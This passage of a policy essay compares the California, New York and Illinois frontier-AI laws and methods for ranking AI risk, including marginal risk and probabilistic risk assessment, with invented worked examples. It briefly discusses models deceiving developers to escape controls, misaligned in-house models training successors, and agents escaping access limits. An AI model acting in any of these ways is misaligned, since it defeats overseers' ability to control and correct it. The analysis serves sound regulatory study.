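| Yearly revenue that brings the strictest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
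| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

All three shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit, which must also examine the developer's internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers there must register with the state. A summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft puts the maximum fine in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

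The laws are triggered by a model, but their duties cover the wider company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called such a mix a sensible intermediate step. In California, a large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and makes sure staff follow the rules. The law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, which prevents the simplest kind of evasion.

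But a revenue test can miss a company that Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover. Suppose a start-up with no revenue raises $3 billion from investors and spends half of it on a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be well above their $1 billion line, but it would not count as a large developer in any of the three states. It would still have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety framework. The revenue test also uses the previous year's figure, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

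Legislators considered other triggers before they settled on these. The first version of the RAISE Act applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and to distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the second rule was a response to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, and notes that it would have missed small, powerful models made by any other technique. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York dropped both cost rules in March 2026 and adopted California's wording. A bill in Michigan would rely on spending alone. It would apply to a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous year.

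California's law became narrower as it passed through the legislature. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them. This protects companies from sudden changes, but it is slower than the European system, in which the Commission can act on its own to designate a model below the compute threshold.

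The California Legislature recognised this gap. It acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. In effect, legislators chose to deal first with the companies they could easily identify.

They also limited which harms count. In California's law, "catastrophic risk" means a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Center for Data Innovation notes that separate state laws cover discrimination and the misuse of personal data, and that these apply according to how people use a system. American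 states therefore use different triggers for different harms.

Congress may replace the state laws on frontier AI. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that used the states' definition of a frontier model. The two then introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It includes independent checks but gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

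### Laws that produce evidence

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, supports the states' emphasis on disclosure, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* likewise presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives the government some means of checking it. Later laws can then draw on what officials have learned.

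This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's problem, but it works only if the reports contain enough information. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't say how to investigate them or what evidence a company must keep. If a developer deletes an agent's records before an investigator asks for them, nobody may learn why the agent misbehaved.

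Most other governments have less freedom to choose between these triggers, because no leading developer is headquartered there. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in twenty such places, including the European Union. The bans they found concern how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can enforce them. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the twenty, only the EU had a binding rule that required developers to evaluate their models.

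### Models that never leave the company

A trigger based on use or reach does not work for a model that its developer keeps to itself. In the example of the model that finished training in August, only employees used it for about three months. If the company had never released it, a regulator who looked at reach and setting of use would have continued to see nothing of interest, even though the model might have been writing the company's software, trading on financial markets or helping to train its successor.

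This problem has already occurred. Andrš cites OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The danger could also grow as companies use AI to develop new AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model with the wrong goals could do lasting damage if its developer used it to build later models or to watch for intruders.

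SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to someone outside, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps in-house. But the law starts to apply when training begins. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became the Illinois law, contains a similar duty.

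These summaries are confidential, so outside researchers cannot check them. The Californian law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. If an internal model broke into another company's computers but injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, its developer would generally have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to escape its controls and had clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. A regulator could therefore receive no official report of the near misses that are most useful as warnings.

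European law is less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, but Andrš warns that they may still apply to some models that stay in-house. One possible basis is Recital 97, an explanatory note in the Act, which treats a model as being on the market if the provider builds it into a system of its own that it sells or puts into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

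Whether a model is exempt therefore depends largely on what "essential" means. A model that only summarises staff meetings would presumably be exempt. One that writes and repairs most of the code behind a public chatbot might not be, though the company could argue that its engineers would otherwise have written the code. A model that trains the next public model is even harder to classify, particularly if it runs only on computers in California. Recitals guide how the law is interpreted but are not binding, so the Commission may have to test this reading in a dispute with a company.

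A spending trigger would avoid that dispute, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI would be covered whether or not it releases anything. The regulator would still need to require the company to describe what its unreleased models can do, which systems they can reach and who can stop them.

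## How the ranking changes between ordinary harm and catastrophe

Even a regulator with all this information would have to decide which kind of harm to count. The systems that do the most harm in an average year may not be the ones that could cause the worst disaster, so people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about how dangerous it is.

### Four systems and two measures

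An example with invented figures shows how much the ranking depends on whether it measures ordinary harm or catastrophe. A national system ranks benefits claims, and some families get their money late. A chatbot with a billion users sometimes gives bad advice. An autonomous agent has only 10,000 users but can break into well-defended computer networks. A specialised scientific tool helps 2,000 biologists predict how changes to a virus would affect it.

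Each system does some harm every year and could also cause one kind of disaster. The scorer could stop payments across the country, an update could make the chatbot's medical advice dangerous, the agent could shut down power grids, and someone could use the tool to start an epidemic. All harm, including injuries and deaths, is measured in dollars so that it can be added up.

| System | People exposed to its everyday errors | Harm every year | Extra harm in a disaster | Yearly chance of disaster |
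|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits scorer | 10 million | $300 million | $2 billion | 1 in 20 |
| Chatbot | 1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | 1 in 50 |
| Autonomous agent | 10,000 | $10 million | $200 billion | 1 in 800 |
| Scientific tool | 2,000 | $1 million | $80 billion | 1 in 800 |

The first measure is expected yearly harm:

expected harm = harm every year + (chance of disaster × extra harm in a disaster)

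For the agent, this is $10 million + $200 billion / 800, or $260 million. The second measure is the largest loss that a system reaches or exceeds in at least one year in 1,000. All four disasters have a yearly probability above 1 in 1,000, so this loss includes the disaster for each system.

| System | Expected yearly harm | Loss in the worst one-in-a-thousand year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $1.2 billion (1st) | $11 billion (3rd) |
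| Benefits scorer | $400 million (2nd) | $2.3 billion (4th) |
| Autonomous agent | $260 million (3rd) | $200 billion (1st) |
| Scientific tool | $101 million (4th) | $80 billion (2nd) |

The number of people exposed best predicts expected harm and puts all four systems in the right order. Reach does slightly worse because it puts the scorer below the agent if the scorer's only direct users are 5,000 caseworkers.

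Capability at a dangerous task, such as attacking a power grid or altering a virus, best predicts how bad a system's worst year will be. Generality is a poor predictor because the tool is narrow, yet its worst year is seven times as bad as the chatbot's. Autonomy is also a poor predictor, because the tool causes no harm until a biologist acts on its predictions.

The example shows only that the order can change, since other figures would produce other rankings. The pattern is still plausible, because the total harm from everyday errors grows with the number of people affected, while the size of a disaster depends more on what a system makes possible.

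The second measure also has a weakness, because it jumps when the chance of disaster crosses 1 in 1,000. If the tool's chance of disaster were 1 in 1,250 instead of 1 in 800, its loss in the worst one-in-a-thousand year would drop from $80 billion to $1 million, and the tool would fall from second place to last. Risk analysts can avoid this jump by averaging the losses over the worst thousandth of years, which would give $64 billion in this case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists both the original measure (value at risk) and the average (conditional value at risk) among the standard ways to express risk.

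### Giving great weight to extreme outcomes

People who care most about the worst year argue that society can compensate claimants for late payments but may never recover from a large enough catastrophe. Older industries treat the worst accidents separately. Ziosi and colleagues note that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, whatever the plant's benefits. The agent in the example, at 1 in 800, would be far above that limit.

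Some official advice on AI reflects this attitude. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes guidance from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology that when a system presents catastrophic risks, developers should safely stop work on it until they can manage those risks. The profile's own list of warning signs for severe or catastrophic harm includes misuse for weapons and loss of control, as well as bias and failures that occur in many places at once. A benefits scorer could therefore qualify if every office in a country relied on it.

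The danger of this attitude is that a frightening scenario can draw attention away from harm that is already happening, such as the $300 million that families lose to the scorer every year. Anyone can raise the loss in a scenario by imagining a worse ending, and it is hard to prove that the ending is impossible.

### Counting only the harm a system adds

Another approach is to judge a system by how much worse off people are with it than without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for applying this approach to general models that anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the extra risk from misuse of such models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

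Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method to assess whether open models add risk. An analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences that exist without them. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies did not show that open models had made the world more dangerous, though they were not necessarily wrong.

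Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method themselves to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for attacks on software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for finding them and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts produce them of a particular person, and some of these models ran on a phone, beyond anyone's control.

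These judgements date from February 2024. The attackers of autumn 2026 often used cheap open models, so an analyst would have to reassess the cyber threat. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

The method has since spread beyond open models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies it to public-sector procurement, comparing a person who works with AI to two people who work without it:

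marginal risk = risk(AI + human) − risk(human + human)

This difference can be negative. If human reviewers working without the scorer would do $500 million of harm a year, the scorer, which does $400 million, prevents $100 million. If bad advice from websites would do $900 million of harm to people without the chatbot, the chatbot adds $300 million. If other free tools could do nine-tenths of what the scientific tool does, it adds about $10 million. If nothing else can do what the agent does, it adds its full $260 million. The scorer falls from second place to last, and the agent is now close behind the chatbot.

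The increase should be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is 10% riskier than the one before, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. Companies can also justify risks by citing the risks other companies take. Under its safety framework, Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including downloadable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier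 Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes the company's assessment depend on how much risk its competitors accept.

European transport rules compare new systems with existing ones too, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art, so the baseline can only get safer. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, or it could compare every model with the world before any of them existed.

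Marginal risk is least useful for dangers with no precedent. Kapoor and colleagues left out AI takeover and risks that nobody has yet thought of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no baseline without AI, so the whole risk is new. Measuring marginal risk also takes more work than most evaluators do. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools.

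An analyst can combine the two attitudes by asking how much a system adds to the chance of a catastrophe. This measure accounts for existing dangers without folding catastrophe into an average of all harms. In the example, the agent ranks first by this measure.

### When nobody can supply a probability

All these calculations need probabilities, and for some outcomes there may be none good enough to use. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish risk from severe uncertainty. Someone who bets on a fair die faces risk, because the possible results and their chances are known. Under severe uncertainty, a person may be able to list the possible results but has no sound way to say how likely each one is.

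One argument is that general-purpose AI often creates severe uncertainty. Once people know that a model can write code, they can foresee that someone might trick it into writing malicious code, but they can't say how likely this is until the model is widely used. Exposure and vulnerability are also hard to estimate because the model's uses are open-ended. A simple rule-based system in a controlled environment is much easier to assess.

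The benefits scorer's figures could come from records of late payments, but no such records exist for the agent's 1 in 800 chance. If the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the agent's expected harm could be anywhere from $12 million to $2.01 billion, which would move it from the least harmful of the four systems to the most harmful. A ranking by expected harm therefore depends mostly on this unknown probability.

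A regulator who allows the agent to operate is acting as if the chance of such outcomes were low enough, even if she never writes it down. Some people think analysts should not put numbers on these outcomes, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision. But other people can at least challenge a written range.

Another option is to look for decisions that work well whatever the probability is. Planners who prepare for climate change test each option against many possible futures, a method called robust decision making. For the agent, an easy-to-impose limit on which networks it can reach might be worthwhile whether the probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, while a complete ban might make sense only near the top of that range. Ziosi and colleagues say the suitability of such methods for the most advanced AI is largely untested.

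### Assessing the properties together

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to make estimates possible despite this uncertainty. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. They can often calculate the chance of a failure from the failure rates of pumps and valves. A language model has no such parts, so the AI version relies on structured judgement.

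An assessor of the agent would work through the following steps:

1. Choose one aspect of the system. The aspects fall into four groups: what it can do, what it knows, what its connections and surroundings allow, and which parts of society it could affect.
2. Imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. The assessor considers harm from doing a task too well, such as breaking into a network, as well as harm from doing it badly.
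3. Trace the path from the aspect to the harm, then work backwards from the harm to check for missed causes.
4. Place the harm in one of six severity levels, which run from at least one death to at least 500 million, with equivalents for money and other damage.
5. Estimate the chance of each step on the path and combine them into one of nine likelihood levels.
6. Look up the risk level, from 0 to 9, in a table of severity against likelihood.

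The fifth step shows where a figure such as 1 in 800 might come from. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent is able to attack a power grid. If it is able to, there is a 5% chance that someone uses it for this in a given year, and if someone does, there is a 5% chance that the attack causes a disaster:

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800

Each of these numbers is still a guess, but people can argue about them separately and replace them as evidence arrives. Assessors also write down their reasons and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, and the final result uses the highest estimate that remains.

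In the published table, the disasters for the agent, the scientific tool and the chatbot all get a risk level of 6, while the scorer's gets a 5. Three very different systems tie because the levels are so broad. The method also gives each system the level of its highest-rated scenario, so that mild scenarios don't dilute the worst. As a result, the billion dollars of harm the chatbot does every year doesn't affect its score.

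Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single score for a whole system hides important differences, so their report card also shows separate results for six kinds of damage, including infrastructure failure and the collapse of public health. These separate results would distinguish the agent from the tool.

The table gives rare catastrophes roughly the weight their size justifies. A 1 in 100 chance of 700 deaths (seven expected deaths) gets a 6, and so does a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths (five expected deaths). Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes the possible scale and a plausible path matter more than a precise probability, and that missing data is a reason for more caution. They accept that the estimates are subjective and hard to validate, and that a thorough assessment takes much time and expertise.

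An assessment can also go out of date. *CENTRY* (2026) treats risk as changing with a system's data, computing resources and conditions of use, and proposes re-estimating it continually from how the system behaves.

### Scoring risks under the AI Act

Other researchers propose assessing risks under the EU AI Act by hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In their earlier paper, Zanotti and colleagues offered this approach as a conceptual foundation rather than a tool for officials. They referred readers to work by Novelli and colleagues from 2023 and 2024 that was meant for direct use with the Act.

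Such a score could correct some odd results of the Act's categories. Zanotti and colleagues cite a criticism that the Act treats medical devices as high-risk regardless of how people use them, while a smartwatch that poses similar risks can avoid that classification because it counts as a lifestyle gadget. A score based on the three components would give the two products similar treatment.

If officials rate each component from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, the result can greatly understate the differences between systems. A system with 1,000 users might get a 1 for exposure and the billion-user chatbot a 5, so the chatbot would count as five times as exposed when it is a million times as exposed. The officials would do better to multiply estimates of real quantities, even rough ones, such as the number of people affected and the average loss to each.

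### Why no single factor comes first

If risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, halving any one of them halves the risk, so it makes little sense to ask which is most important. For a given system, it is more useful to ask which is easiest to reduce.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage, and first estimates the harm each would do without AI. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), AI can then increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success.

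Suppose 1,000 attackers make ten attempts each a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The yearly harm is $5 million. AI then brings in 50% more attackers, doubles the attempts each one makes and doubles the success rate.

| Change | Yearly harm | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more attackers | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Twice as many attempts each | $10 million | $5 million |
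| Twice the success rate | $10 million | $5 million |
| All three together | $30 million | $25 million |

The three separate increases add up to $12.5 million, half of the combined increase. The other half comes from the changes happening together, and there is no single correct way to divide it among them.

Sometimes every factor is necessary. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a sophisticated attack that is possible only with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. People who blame capability for such an attack and people who blame access can both be right.

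Prediction is a different matter, because a factor can predict risk well just by varying a lot. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(risk) = log(hazard) + log(exposure) + log(vulnerability)

If exposure differs between systems by a factor of a million and hazard by a factor of ten, exposure will account for most of the differences in risk. Among systems with about the same number of users, it will account for hardly any. Researchers who study different groups of systems could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the best predictor of risk.

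### How to compare the predictors properly

To compare the properties fairly, researchers would start with a census of the AI systems deployed in one country, including those that never caused trouble and so never reached an incident database. If a census were too expensive, they could take a random sample and add extra systems of rare kinds, such as autonomous agents.

Raters would record each system's properties before deployment, because knowing that a system ruined thousands of families could lead them to rate its setting as more sensitive. Two raters would assess each system separately to show whether inspectors can agree on properties such as autonomy.

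The researchers would then follow every system for, say, three years and look equally hard for harm in all of them. They might recheck 500 randomly chosen decisions in each welfare office, whether or not anyone had complained. Without such checks, an office that hears appeals would again look worse than one that ignores them.

Finally, the researchers would test their predictions on later systems. They might find the combination of properties that best predicts harm among systems deployed in 2027, then use it to rank those deployed in 2029. Suppose an inspector can visit only 100 of 1,000 new systems. If she chose at random, she would expect to find about 10% of the harm. If choosing by exposure found 40%, and adding setting of use raised that to 60%, the researchers would know how much setting of use improves the ranking. They would still need an experiment to learn whether changing a property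 makes a system safer.

Most of the necessary data does not exist in a usable form. Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds: where organisations use models, how people use the products built on them, and what harm results. Companies disclose little about where models are used, record how people use the products inconsistently, and mostly report harm voluntarily. Ziosi and colleagues list how to collect and link all three kinds of data as an open problem.

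Even with good data, the study would suffer from range restriction, which makes a predictor look weaker when it varies little within the sample. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it may predict scoring poorly among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. The study would contain few systems for uses that the law bans, and it would miss many of the most capable models because developers often use these internally first. If every agent in the sample needed approval for payments, the study could not measure the risk from agents that can pay without it. If organisations gave autonomy only to systems they already trusted, autonomy might even appear to make systems safer.

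The absence of catastrophes is a greater limit. Suppose the sample includes 20 agents like the one in the example, followed for three years, which makes 60 agent-years. With a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 800, there is a 93% chance that none of them causes one:

(1 − 1/800)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.93

Sixty agent-years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent's yearly chance of causing one is below about 1 in 20. At a chance of 1 in 20, the expected harm from each agent would be $10 billion a year, so even a perfect record would be very weak evidence that the agents were safe enough.

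The researchers could learn more from the early steps toward a disaster, which happen more often. If agents got past their access limits 12 times in those 60 agent-years, the rate for that step would be about one escape per five agent-years. The researchers would still have to guess the chance that such an escape leads to a disaster, but they would be guessing one number instead of three.
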